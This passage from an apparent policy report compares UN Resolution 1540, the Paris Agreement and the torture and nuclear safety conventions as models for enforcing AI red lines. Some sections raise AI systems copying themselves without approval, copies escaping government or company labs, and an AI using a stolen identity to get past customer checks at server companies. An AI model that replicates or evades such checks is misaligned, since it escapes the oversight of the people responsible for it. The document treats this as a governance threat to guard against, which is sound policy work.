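### Who has reported, and what the matrices show

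By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had filed a first report. The number has not changed since at least March 2022, judging by the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023), although the committee has written to the states that have not reported and met some of them privately. Comparing this 96 percent participation with the Biological Weapons Convention's rate of about 60 percent in 2024 is unfair to the convention, because it asks for a report every year, while a state that wrote to the 1540 Committee once in 2004 still counts.

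States filed most of their reports early. By April 2016, 176 states had filed 427 reports, 331 of which dated from 2004 to 2008, and 61 of those states had reported only once. The number of reports reached 539 in August 2025, but only two states had sent additional information since March 2024.

The 2016 review found 30,632 measures on record, or 48 percent of the possible total. This was about 7 percent more than in 2011. Western states had 85 percent of the possible measures and African states 28 percent. A low percentage isn't always a failure, since a country with no nuclear industry has less use for detailed rules on moving nuclear material.

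The rise varied by type of weapon. Measures on chemical weapons increased by 15 percent, and the number of states with a law against private manufacture of them rose from 135 to 161. Biological weapons had the weakest coverage. In 2016, only 116 states specifically banned private possession of them, and the other 77 had no such ban on record.

| Measure on record | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
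|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible measures, 2016 | 51% | 50% | 42% |
| States with border controls, 2011 and 2016 | 163, 178 | 166, 179 | 167, 176 |
| States with export control laws, 2011 and 2016 | 116, 137 | 124, 130 | 113, 103 |
| States with control lists, 2011 and 2016 | 79, 94 | 85, 108 | 72, 77 |

The number of countries recorded as having biological export laws fell from 113 to 103. Ten countries are unlikely to have repealed theirs, so the experts may have changed how they classified some laws, or one of the figures may be wrong. Small changes in the matrices are therefore weak evidence that national laws have changed.

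The latest comprehensive review, from November 2022, found that states had strengthened their prohibitions, but that some still lacked the money, expertise or legal framework to implement the resolution fully. The previous review had reached much the same conclusion.

### A law on record and a law in use

A matrix entry shows that a rule exists but not whether anyone applies it, so a country could have a very full matrix even if none of its customs officers could recognize a centrifuge part. According to the 2016 background paper, most of the new nuclear measures were changes to legal frameworks, and enforcement measures had not kept pace. Even an entry under enforcement usually refers to a penalty in a statute, not to a prosecution.

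Older laws can also raise a state's score. On financing, the committee mostly counted general laws against funding terrorism if they could possibly cover weapons of mass destruction. Very few states had a law specifically on financing such weapons.

According to UNODA, several export control officials said at a forum in Manila in March 2026 that licensing procedures and control lists alone could no longer show whether a system was effective. Better measures would include the number of licences a government refused, shipments it stopped and people it prosecuted. Under an AI agreement, governments could report similar figures from the start, such as how many models a regulator tested and how many releases it delayed.

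It is also unclear how many of the new laws exist because of the resolution. No study seems to isolate its effect, and one would be hard to do because the resolution bound every state on the same day, leaving no comparison group. The committee mentions other causes. Most states have safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which encourage them to legislate, and states that use more nuclear energy tend to have more nuclear measures. Recorded measures in Africa rose by 10 percent as the committee worked more closely with African governments, but the African Union was promoting the resolution at the same time.

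In Malaysia's case, it is difficult to separate the resolution's influence from other causes. The country's 2010 Strategic Trade Act closed the gap that Khan's network had used. The resolution gave Malaysia a legal duty and a rough outline of what the law should include. But the government also wanted better relations with the United States, and it brought the bill to parliament shortly before a nuclear security summit in Washington.

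The resolution imposes the same duties for all three types of weapons, so differences between the treaties probably explain why biological measures lag behind. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and an organization that presses its members to legislate, while the Biological Weapons Convention has neither. The committee also cautions that global treaties contain fewer binding rules on biological security. If this explanation is right, some of the national laws in the matrices result from stronger treaties, and a system with only laws and reports would achieve less than the overall figures suggest.

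### The Security Council as legislator

The Council usually responds to a particular conflict or country, but in Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, its 15 members wrote permanent rules for the criminal law of every state, including the large majority that had no vote. Critics, including India and Pakistan, objected that the UN Charter did not make the Council a world legislature and that new general rules should come from treaties, which states can decline to join. The drafting made matters worse because, according to Reaching Critical Will, the five permanent members, all nuclear powers, discussed the American draft among themselves for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members or the public.

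According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the Council could lay down binding rules under Chapter VII because it had first declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace. This answers the narrow legal question, but it also supports the critics' larger worry, because the Council could describe many other global problems as threats to peace and legislate on those too.

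Supporters have a better argument, which is that a treaty would have taken years to negotiate and the countries most useful to smugglers could have stayed out. The Council also tried to reassure critics by stating that nothing in the resolution changes the rights and duties of parties to the existing weapons treaties. The Acronym Institute notes that some distrust remained, perhaps more because of the process than the text.

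The resolution was probably worth the resentment, because a smuggling network can move to whichever country has the weakest law. But the Council can only order a state to pass a law. The state's own parliament, police and courts have to make it work, and governments that felt ignored may do the minimum.

The case for universal rules is at least as strong for AI systems that can copy themselves across borders, but the United States and China can each veto them. If the two agreed on a rule, they could bind nearly every other country within weeks.

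### Restraining private actors and restraining states

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organization "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A Biopreparat scientist who prepared anthrax for weapons on government orders would not meet this definition. The resolution forbids governments to help non-state actors get the weapons and leaves governments' own programmes to the treaties.

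This limit helps explain why the resolution was easy to accept. Governments want to keep nerve gas away from private citizens whether or not the UN tells them to, so complying requires little sacrifice. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about undemanding treaties applies here too. The resolution is most likely to change conduct in countries that want better controls but lack the lawyers and trained staff to introduce them.

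On weapons uplift, the laws that the resolution requires should already cover an AI company that knowingly helps a terrorist build a weapon. They probably do not cover a company whose poorly safeguarded chatbot gives the same help, since criminal laws on assistance generally require knowledge or intent. Governments would also need preventive rules, like the controls on materials in the resolution's third paragraph. Laboratories must track dangerous pathogens and lock them up, and AI developers could similarly be required to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect the model files from theft.

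Governments could introduce some of these rules under the existing text. They must control technology on their national control lists that could help someone design or produce the weapons. A state that put certain AI models on its list would arguably have to secure them and control their export. But no state has to list any model, and only 77 had a control list for biological items in 2016.

Neither approach would restrain a government that used AI in its own weapons programme. A rule modelled on Resolution 1540 would therefore deal with terrorists and careless companies, but not with the most capable offenders.

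Autonomous replication is a better fit, because governments gain little from it no matter who runs the system. The law would have to apply to people and companies, since a court cannot punish software. It could require developers to log every running copy, and companies that rent out servers to check their customers. Private firms already do comparable work under export control laws. The logistics company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UN experts in March 2026 that it screens all shipments, customers and vendors. A server company could similarly check that a real person is responsible for each new account, although an AI system with a stolen identity might still get through.

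A ban on replication should not use the resolution's definition of a non-state actor, because that would exempt armed forces and government laboratories. They run AI agents too, and a copy that escapes from one of them is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company. Governments would give up little if the ban covered these agencies, because it would apply only to copying that no human had approved. A military could still authorize software to spread itself, so the law would also need to specify who may give approval and for how many copies.

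## The Paris Agreement: national pledges, reports and review

Resolution 1540 requires governments to restrain private actors, which most of them wanted to do anyway. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers the greenhouse gas emissions of whole economies, which are far more expensive to control. It aims to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and, if possible, to 1.5°C. It is the largest test of pledge and review, a system in which each state sets its own target and others examine its progress.

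Governments chose this system after a stricter one, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, disappointed them. Kyoto set binding emissions limits for richer countries, and a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess later, plus a 30 percent penalty. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, on course to miss its limit by a wide margin, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and escaped the penalty. The Paris negotiators gave up binding targets and penalties, and nearly every country joined the agreement.

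### From pledge to review

The agreement runs in cycles of five years, with shorter reporting cycles inside them.

1. Every five years, each state submits a pledge, officially called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The government chooses the target and its form, so one country may promise an absolute cut and another only lower emissions per unit of economic output.
2. Each new pledge should go further than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". Nobody has the authority to reject a pledge that doesn't.
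3. Every two years, the state reports its emissions and its progress towards the target. Small island states and the poorest countries may report when they can.
4. Experts from other countries review the report. Other governments can then question the state in writing and at an open session.
5. Every five years, a global stocktake compares the efforts of all countries together with the goal. It does not grade individual countries. The first ended in 2023 and the next is due in 2028.
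6. A committee of 12 experts follows up when a state fails to submit a required document. It can talk to the government, suggest a plan and publish a finding that the document is missing, but it cannot impose a penalty.

The stocktake comes two years before each round of pledges so that governments can respond to it. The UNFCCC secretariat's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) examined 64 new pledges and found that 88 percent of the states said the first stocktake had informed their plans, and 80 percent explained how. A government can easily add such a statement to a target it has already chosen, so these figures are weak evidence that the stocktake changed any targets.

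### What is legally binding

The agreement makes the procedure binding and leaves the result to each government.

| Legally binding | Not legally binding |
|---|---|
| Submit a pledge every five years | Choose a target of any particular size |
| Adopt domestic measures that aim to achieve the pledge | Reach the target |
| Report on emissions and progress | Follow the reviewers' advice |
| Take part in the expert review | Close the gap that a stocktake reveals |

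Under the Paris Agreement, a state that promises to cut its emissions by 40 percent and achieves only 10 percent has not broken international law, provided that it tried and filed its reports. But a state does break the law if it never reports, even if it cuts its emissions by half.

The American delegation almost prevented a deal over this distinction. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers noticed that the final text said rich countries "shall" adopt targets for their whole economies, instead of the "should" they had expected. A new legal duty might have required approval by the US Senate, which would almost certainly have refused. The secretariat corrected the word as a drafting error, and the conference adopted the agreement that evening.

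The Biological Weapons Convention does the reverse. Its ban on weapons is legally binding, but states disagree about whether they must file the annual declarations. An AI agreement could combine the binding parts of both treaties by legally banning autonomous replication and requiring states to report on it. Governments have accepted both kinds of duty before, though not in the same treaty, and neither requires inspectors.

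### What expert review adds

The expert review goes beyond plain self-reporting because the reviewers can repeat part of the calculation. Governments mostly don't measure their emissions directly. For each source, they multiply the amount of some activity by the emissions that one unit of it causes, and then add up the results:

E = Σ (activity × emission factor)

For example, a country that burns 10 million tonnes of coal, at 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, emits 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal. Reviewers can compare the amount of coal with trade and energy statistics and ask why a government used an unusually low emission factor. They send questions, receive extra data and publish a report that lists what the government should improve. Some reviews include a visit to the country on dates that suit the host.

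The review teams can point out errors in a government's report, such as miscounted methane from cattle, but they may not judge whether its target is adequate or its policies are wise. They must also work in a way that is "non-intrusive" and respects sovereignty. Campaigners and research groups use the published reports to judge whether targets are adequate.

This puts the Paris Agreement on the fourth rung of the ladder of enforcement, one above the minimal model. A respectable number of countries have taken part in its reporting and review. By November 2026, 140 parties had filed a first progress report, experts had completed 112 reviews, and other governments were questioning 80 parties, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a proposed decision for that month's climate conference in Turkey.

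Many of the reports, which were due at the end of 2024, were late. Only 101 had arrived by mid-April 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). Those 101 covered about three quarters of global emissions, so the late countries were mostly smaller emitters.

An AI agreement would need figures that reviewers could check in the same way, such as how many AI agents a developer ran, how many servers it rented and how many alarms its monitoring system raised.

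### Who files, and when

More than 90 percent of countries missed the 10 February 2025 deadline for the latest pledges, according to Daily Excelsior's *Global climate action too slow despite progress under Paris Agreement*. Most eventually submitted their pledges.

| Date | Parties with a new pledge |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

The last figure is about 86 percent of the parties, much higher than the 60 percent that filed biological declarations in 2024. But the officials who file biological declarations were more punctual, and about a third of them met their deadline in 2025. Several ministries have to agree on a climate pledge because it affects energy prices, farming and jobs, whereas a declaration about laboratories is often an update of last year's form.

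The dates on which states filed their pledges suggest an easy way to get reports sooner. UNDP (2025), the UN's development agency, counted 62 pledges by mid-October 2025. Of these, 32 had arrived in September, the last month for inclusion in the secretariat's annual summary. UNDP counted another 53 parties that filed in November, around the yearly climate conference. Governments apparently ignored the formal deadline but hurried to file before events where their absence would be noticed. The body that receives AI reports could therefore publish a summary just before an annual meeting and name the states that had not reported.

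Late filing also damaged the review. *NDCs 2035* (Table.Media, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the secretariat could not estimate future temperatures because only a third of countries had submitted pledges. The early pledges were also misleading, and judging any reporting system by the first states to report will probably make it look too good. The first 64 parties pledged to cut their combined emissions to 17 percent below the 2019 level by 2035. A year later, the secretariat added up the plans of 154 countries and found a cut of only 6 percent, or 9 percent if poorer countries received the support they had asked for, according to the AFP report *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (Muser Press, 2026). The early group had included the United States, whose pledge no longer counted, and many large emitters with weaker plans had since joined.

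### Projected warming

The clearest test of the agreement is how much warming scientists expect by 2100. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, publish comparable estimates every year. Each gives one figure for warming under governments' current policies and another for warming if governments keep their pledges.

| Estimate | Current policies | Pledges for 2030 or 2035 met |
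|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, December 2015 | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

The draft decision in Turkey described the change since Paris more generously, as a fall in projected warming from more than 4°C to around 2.6°C. These figures are not comparable, because the first comes from some of the projections made before the agreement, while the second assumes that every government will keep all its promises. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under the policies in place has fallen by 0.9°C since Paris, which is still a large improvement.

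Its estimate for the pledges has hardly changed in 11 years. In 2015, the pledges were far more ambitious than the policies, but the policies have since almost caught up. Supporters of the agreement can say that governments largely delivered what they promised. Critics can answer that the original pledges were forecasts of what countries were going to do anyway, and that the later rounds, which were supposed to become steadily more ambitious, added very little. The temperature estimates alone are not enough to show which side is right.

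Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) concludes that collective action has essentially stalled for five years, with good and bad policies cancelling each other out. The world would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 to get onto the best path still available. The new pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent, according to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

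The United States has left the agreement twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined about three months later. The second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The rules require only a written notice and a year's wait, and the other parties imposed no penalty either time. UNEP's lead author, Anne Olhoff, expects the change in US policy to add about 0.1°C of warming by the end of the century, according to *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Climate Action Tracker estimates the effect of removing the US targets at 0.06 to 0.07°C.

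The review has therefore done well at showing governments how far they are from the goal and which countries are responsible. Governments have been much less able to agree on what to do about the shortfall. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes how, at the November 2026 conference, the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposed pact, which contained no clear language on curbing fossil fuels.

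### How much credit the agreement deserves

Part of the fall in projected warming comes from changes in how it is calculated. UNEP's estimate of warming under the pledges dropped by 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025, but a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of that, and the US withdrawal was about to cancel another 0.1°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) said the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies rose slightly in 2026, mostly because of better historical data.

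Cheap technology explains much of the rest. UNEP reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. Germany's subsidies and China's factories had sharply lowered the price of solar panels before Paris. The agreement may have sped this up by convincing investors that governments were serious, and UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But countries can adopt such policies for their own reasons, such as clean air or energy security.

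China is the most important example of how a government can present an existing trend as a concession. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* points out that China accounted for 89 percent of the growth in world coal use from 1990 to 2011. By 2014, China had almost stopped increasing its coal use because of smog, and the government then included this change in its pledge. Compared with forecasts based on the earlier boom, the pledge looked like a diplomatic triumph. The example is less clear than it seemed at the time, because Chinese coal use later rose to new records.

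Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since then, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The agreement may have helped, but so may cheap solar panels, a slower Chinese economy and the pandemic. As with Resolution 1540, nearly every country joined at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. In a lecture before the agreement existed, the economist Scott Barrett (2015) warned that nobody would have this counterfactual even after years of waiting, and proposed testing the agreement's approach in a laboratory instead.

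The agreement probably deserves some credit for the fall, and most likely a minority of it.

### Why a country might keep its pledge

A stable climate is a public good, so every country benefits from it whether or not it cuts its own emissions. Each country therefore has an incentive to free-ride by continuing to pollute while others make cuts. Pledge and review is supposed to counter this incentive by making poor performance embarrassing. A small calculation shows when that can work.

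Suppose that cutting one more tonne of emissions costs a country $60 and brings it $10 in benefits from a cooler climate. The world as a whole may gain far more, but the country loses $50. Suppose also that a bad review harms the country's government through foreign criticism or trouble with voters. This harm is equivalent to $30 for a tonne that others think it should have promised but didn't, and $20 for a tonne that it promised but did not cut. These numbers are illustrative.

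| What the government does about this tonne | Cost |
|---|---|
| Promises the cut and makes it | $50 |
| Promises the cut and doesn't make it | $20 |
| Leaves the cut out of its pledge | $30 |

The government will make the promise and break it. If a broken promise cost $40 instead, it would choose a weak pledge and keep it. Let n be the net cost of the cut, s the damage from a weak pledge and r the damage from a broken one. Review then changes conduct only if

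0 < n < min(r, s)

When n is higher than either penalty, the government loses less by accepting that penalty than by making the cut. When n is below zero, the country would make the cut without any agreement.

The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that many countries need stronger policies to meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges, while those on track have typically set targets much weaker than their current trends. When a pledge allows more emissions than a country is likely to produce, Climate Action Tracker uses its own forecast instead, so even the 2.6°C figure in the table includes cuts that some governments never promised.

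Supporters expect repeated rounds to improve the numbers. Governments can lower n by learning from each other which policies are cheap. In 2025, 89 percent of the first 64 parties had a target for their whole economy, up from 81 percent of the same parties in the previous round. The increase is modest, but it makes moving emissions into a sector that no target covers harder.

Domestic pressure can raise r and s, because a public promise gives voters, opposition parties and courts something to hold a government to. In Germany, for example, the constitutional court found in 2021 that the national climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to the years after 2030. The judges drew on the Paris temperature goal, which the law had adopted. The government then raised its target for emissions cuts by 2030 from 55 to 65 percent. No international body could have ordered that change,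 and it would not have happened in a country without independent courts.

Governments' ability to leave also limits how high the penalties can go. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when staying became expensive. Stronger penalties in the Paris Agreement would make some countries work harder and encourage others to follow the United States in leaving. Linking the agreement to trade might make leaving more costly, as the Beijing statement on AI proposes with its rule on market access. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found in the laboratory that such a link can help or hurt, depending on how much the players gain from trade compared with the public good, because they may lose both.

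By this reasoning, criticism could help enforce a ban on autonomous replication, because logs and tests cost so little that moderate embarrassment could be enough to secure compliance. Criticism would have little effect on a state that wants an AI-assisted weapons programme.

### Experiments on pledges and criticism

Barrett tested the main idea with another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016). Groups of players went through a simplified version of the Paris process. Each group chose a collective target, each player pledged a contribution, and each then decided how much to pay into a common fund. In some groups, players could also review one another and express approval or disapproval, and the researchers compared these groups with groups that had no review.

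In standard theory, the review is "cheap talk" because disapproval costs no one any money. But people often care about disapproval anyway, and earlier experiments had shown that social feedback can change what players do. Barrett and Dannenberg found that review was more likely to raise targets and pledges than actual contributions. Where average contributions did rise, they rose relatively little.

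Criticism may hurt governments more than it hurts laboratory participants, who will probably never meet again, because governments face voters, courts and newspapers and deal with each other for decades. But climate policy involves far more money than a laboratory experiment, so the temptation to break a promise is greater. The experiment is good evidence that reviewing promises can improve the promises without improving what people do to keep them.

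By contrast, in a laboratory test published in 2021, pledge and review made groups more efficient in every setting the researchers tried, including some where theory predicted no gain. The researchers had simplified a bargaining model in which players propose contributions and then accept or reject the whole set, so cooperative players can find out without risk whether the others are willing too. The Paris Agreement has no vote on the whole set of pledges, so each government's pledge stands whatever the others promise.

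States could apply this lesson to AI by exchanging drafts of their national laws first and bringing them into force only when all the important states have accepted the whole package. The treaty would take longer, but no government would have to restrain its own companies before it knew what its rivals had agreed to.

Public opinion is also part of the mechanism. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) describes three survey experiments on national samples of Americans. Randomly chosen groups read different accounts of how countries behaved under the agreement and how foreign governments reacted. The paper reports that foreign criticism increased public support for keeping the commitment.

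Criticism worked best against a country that had done part of what it promised. It was less effective against countries that had done nothing, which are the ones that others most need to influence. A government that had partly complied could weaken the criticism by defending its record. Democrats were more receptive than Republicans, and criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

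In a companion study, *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2020) found that Americans supported emissions policies much more in scenarios where their country had joined the agreement, even though its target was voluntary. This suggests that the commitment itself affects public opinion. Yet the United States has now left the agreement twice. Opinions expressed in a survey do not directly determine a president's decisions, and a president whose supporters dislike an agreement may gain from foreign criticism for leaving it.

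Other research is mixed. A survey experiment on a hypothetical treaty against explosive weapons found that praise from other countries made people more willing to join, while shaming had no such effect. That treaty resembles an AI red line more closely than an emissions target does. But the experiment only tested willingness to join, and criticism may work better on a country that has already made a promise.

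People who attend climate conferences have more faith in public criticism. In a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists, reported in UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*, 77 percent agreed with using the agreement's reports to name and shame countries, and 57 percent expected this to have a substantial effect. They thought it would work best in countries with good political institutions, strong public concern about the climate and ambitious commitments, which are also the countries that need the least persuading. These experts know the process well, but many have spent their careers on it and may overrate it.

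### Gradual targets and absolute limits

Partial success counts for much less with AI red lines than with climate targets, and this is the most important difference between them. A country that promised to cut emissions by 40 percent and managed 30 has still made three-quarters of the promised cut. A pledge to reduce unauthorized replication by 40 percent by 2035 would make no sense, because one self-copying system may be enough to cause the harm.

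Partial participation can still help with a limit of this kind, because each careful developer lowers the chance of a breach. How much it helps depends on which developers the risk comes from. The table compares 20 equal emitters with 20 AI developers in two illustrative cases. In each row, 19 of the 20 reduce their own emissions or risk to zero.

| Case | Before | After 19 of 20 comply |
|---|---|---|
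| Emissions, with equal shares | 100 units | 5 units |
| Chance of a breach in a year, if each developer has a 1% risk | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| Chance of a breach in a year, if 19 have a 0.1% risk and one has 20% | 21.5% | 20.0% |

In the second row, the agreement works as well as a climate agreement would. In the third, near-universal compliance achieves almost nothing because the only dangerous developer stayed out. The third row is probably more realistic, since careless developers and the governments that protect them are the least likely to join a treaty. By contrast, when a large emitter such as the United States leaves the Paris Agreement, other countries' cuts keep their value.

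Outsiders can also measure emissions much more easily than AI behaviour. The United States had left the Paris Agreement by the time UNEP published its 2026 report, but UNEP could still calculate, using only fuel and electricity statistics, that American emissions had risen by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country. Public data contain no comparable record of AI systems' activity, so if a state left an AI agreement, outsiders might be unable to tell what its systems were doing.

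Even for emissions, these estimates have limits. UNEP's total for 2025 is 58.4 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion, and UNEP cannot tell whether emissions rose or fell. The uncertainty is especially large for forests and farmland, where there are no fuel bills to check. Monitoring an AI agreement would be more like estimating emissions from forests and farmland than from power stations.

Five more years of emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. That is harmful, though a government that wastes one round of pledges can do better in the next. But even the Biological Weapons Convention's annual schedule would be too slow for a self-copying AI system.

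The Paris Agreement also contains something close to a red line, the 1.5°C limit. UNEP concluded in 2026 that the world will exceed it. The scientists defined a new best case instead of declaring the agreement a failure. In this case, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about a 50 percent chance of success. This path would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The change was sensible, because every tenth of a degree still matters, but it shows that under pledge and review, a limit can be loosened when governments don't meet it. Similarly, after the first few breaches of an AI red line, states might begin to discuss how many are acceptable.

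One advantage of absolute limits is that everybody can aim for the same target. Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*, review laboratory games in which a group suffers a large loss unless its members together do enough to prevent it. In one well-known game, players who knew the exact threshold for the loss almost always cooperated to avoid it. When they knew only that the threshold lay within a range, cooperation collapsed, because each player hoped that a smaller effort would be enough.

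A clear definition could therefore improve compliance more than a review. Developers can tell exactly what would break the rule "no copies without a named person's approval". The limit is uncertain in the ban on help that makes a weapon "materially" easier to build, and companies would be tempted to work as close to it as they dared.

Pledge and review suits the safeguards around a red line better than the red line itself, because safeguards come in degrees. A state could promise to test a rising share of its frontier models before release, or to shorten the time its companies need to find and shut down an unauthorized copy. Experts from other countries could check those figures every few months. The ban itself would have to be the same for every state from the first day, because a state allowed to set its own target for replication could set one above zero.

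## Reports questioned by outsiders: torture, nuclear safety and money laundering

The experts who review climate reports may correct a government's figures but may not judge its policies. Three other regimes leave enforcement to national law but let outsiders question governments more closely. Independent experts question governments about torture, and governments question each other about nuclear safety. For money laundering, foreign officials visit a country, grade its laws and can put it on a public list that banks read.

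### Torture: questions from independent experts

The UN Convention against Torture, in force since 1987, contains a red line in the strict sense, because under it no emergency, war or order from a superior can justify torture. Each party must make torture a crime in its own law and report on its measures within a year of joining, then at least every four years.

The reports go to the Committee Against Torture, ten independent experts whom the parties elect. A review has four stages:

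1. The government describes its laws and gives figures on allegations, investigations and prosecutions.
2. Campaign groups and other organizations can send "shadow reports", which add to the government's account or contradict it.
3. The experts question a government delegation in person and compare its answers with the other sources.
4. The committee publishes recommendations, and it can ask at the next review what the state did about them.

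A state that ignores the recommendations faces no penalty, and many states report late or not at all. Of the 162 parties at the end of 2017, 25 had never filed a first report and another 37 had a later one overdue (Creamer and Simmons 2019, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*). Somalia's first report was 26 years late. The committee has therefore begun to review some states that have not reported, so a government can no longer avoid its questions by not reporting. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such procedure.

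The shadow reports are the main improvement on the minimal model. For reviews between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five for each government report, and in most years local organizations sent more than international ones did. In Ecuador's case, a local foundation described ill-treatment in places of detention that did not fit the government's account, and the committee included the discrepancy in its conclusions. Local groups wrote most about governments that used torture fairly often, and were understandably much more reluctant to write where torture was systematic.

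### Do repeated reviews reduce torture?

Creamer and Simmons tested this with data on 154 parties from 1988 to 2014. They scored each country's conduct on torture and related abuses, such as disappearances and unlawful killings. A score of zero is the average over all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation.

A simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed countries would be misleading, because states willing to improve may also be more willing to report. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that states report more if their neighbours do, if they are more committed to human rights and if their institutions are more capable. Commitment to human rights and capable institutions could reduce torture without any review.

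The error could be large. Suppose that 100 committed countries each score 1, 100 reluctant countries each score 0, and reviews change nothing. If 80 committed countries and 20 reluctant ones are reviewed, the reviewed group averages 0.8 and the unreviewed group 0.2. Comparing the two groups would suggest that reviews raise the score by 0.6, when their true effect is zero.

Creamer and Simmons dealt with this by weighting. They estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in each year, given its wealth, population, institutions, past conduct and previous reviews. They then gave more weight to countries that did something unlikely. In its simplest form, the weight is

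w = 1 / (probability of what the country actually did)

In the example, each committed country that had a review counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, countries, and each reluctant one as 1/0.2, or 5. The 80 committed countries then count as 100, and so do the 20 reluctant ones. Weighting balances the unreviewed countries in the same way, so the reviewed and unreviewed groups both average 0.5 and the false effect disappears.

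With this method, a single review had an effect of 0.15, barely distinguishable from zero. A longer history of reviews mattered more. Each additional review raised a country's score two years later by about 0.235. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the army and police.

Weighting corrects only for differences that researchers can measure, and nobody can directly measure a government's will to improve. Creamer and Simmons therefore calculated how large a hidden advantage among the reviewed countries would have to be to undermine their result. An advantage of 0.1, less than half the estimated effect, made the result lose significance at the usual 5 percent level. At the more lenient 10 percent level, the result remained significant with an advantage of 0.16. The reporting countries also started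 with worse scores than those that never reported and later overtook them, which supports the result.

The study is fairly good evidence that repeated reviews help a little. It's weaker evidence for the minimal model, because the researchers measured the effect of a review with questions and recommendations, not of filing a report that nobody discusses. The improvement is also slow, since a state reviewed every four years needs eight years to go through two reviews.

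Creamer and Simmons think reviews work mainly by informing people inside the country. In 15 Latin American countries, newspapers wrote more about the torture convention in the year of a review, and some of the extra attention lasted into the next year. Legislators used the recommendations too. In May 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its definition of torture into line with the convention, and the president proposed a bill that September. It failed. Another bill, introduced in 2014, became law in 2016, but without an article that would have ruled out amnesties and time limits for prosecution.

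Argentina took even longer to set up a national body that could inspect prisons, which the committee had recommended in 2004. Parliament acted in 2012, prompted more by a visit from members of a related UN subcommittee than by eight years of written recommendations.

Like criticism of climate pledges, outside questioning of a government's reports works best where people at home can embarrass that government. Creamer and Simmons expect it to be weak in stable autocracies, whose reports often conceal problems. An AI agreement with the same kind of review would therefore put more pressure on the United States than on China, and American negotiators would probably notice this imbalance.

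### Nuclear safety: questions from other governments

The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in October 1996, ten years after the Chernobyl disaster, and had 77 parties by early 2015, according to *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which hosts the parties' meetings. The convention requires each state to have safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator that is separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. It sets few technical limits, and each state enforces its own rules.

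About every three years, each party to the nuclear safety convention writes a long report on how it meets the convention's articles. The other parties read it and send written questions. They then meet in Vienna, where each country presents its report to a group of others, answers more questions and receives a list of challenges to address in its next report. Most of the questioners are regulators who know the subject well, but they are also colleagues who will face questions themselves the same week. The group sessions are closed to the public, so campaigners cannot contradict a government there as they can before the torture committee.

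Japan's case shows that this process can find some problems and miss others. In September 2010, six months before the Fukushima accident, the Government of Japan submitted its *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010). The country had 54 working reactors, which produced about 29 percent of its electricity. According to the report, safety measures had made a severe accident so unlikely that it was "technologically inconceivable".

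The previous review had already touched on a serious weakness when it challenged Japan to consider back-fitting, which means applying new safety requirements to old plants. Japan replied that its plants had been built with enough of a safety margin and that it had not made back-fitting mandatory. The other governments could only raise the matter again at the next meeting. That meeting opened in April 2011, less than four weeks after an earthquake and tsunami had caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi.

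Japan had also invited a closer examination. In June 2007, ten experts from nine countries and a few IAEA staff spent six days with the Japanese regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). They interviewed officials, watched an inspection and visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power station. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) noted that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily.

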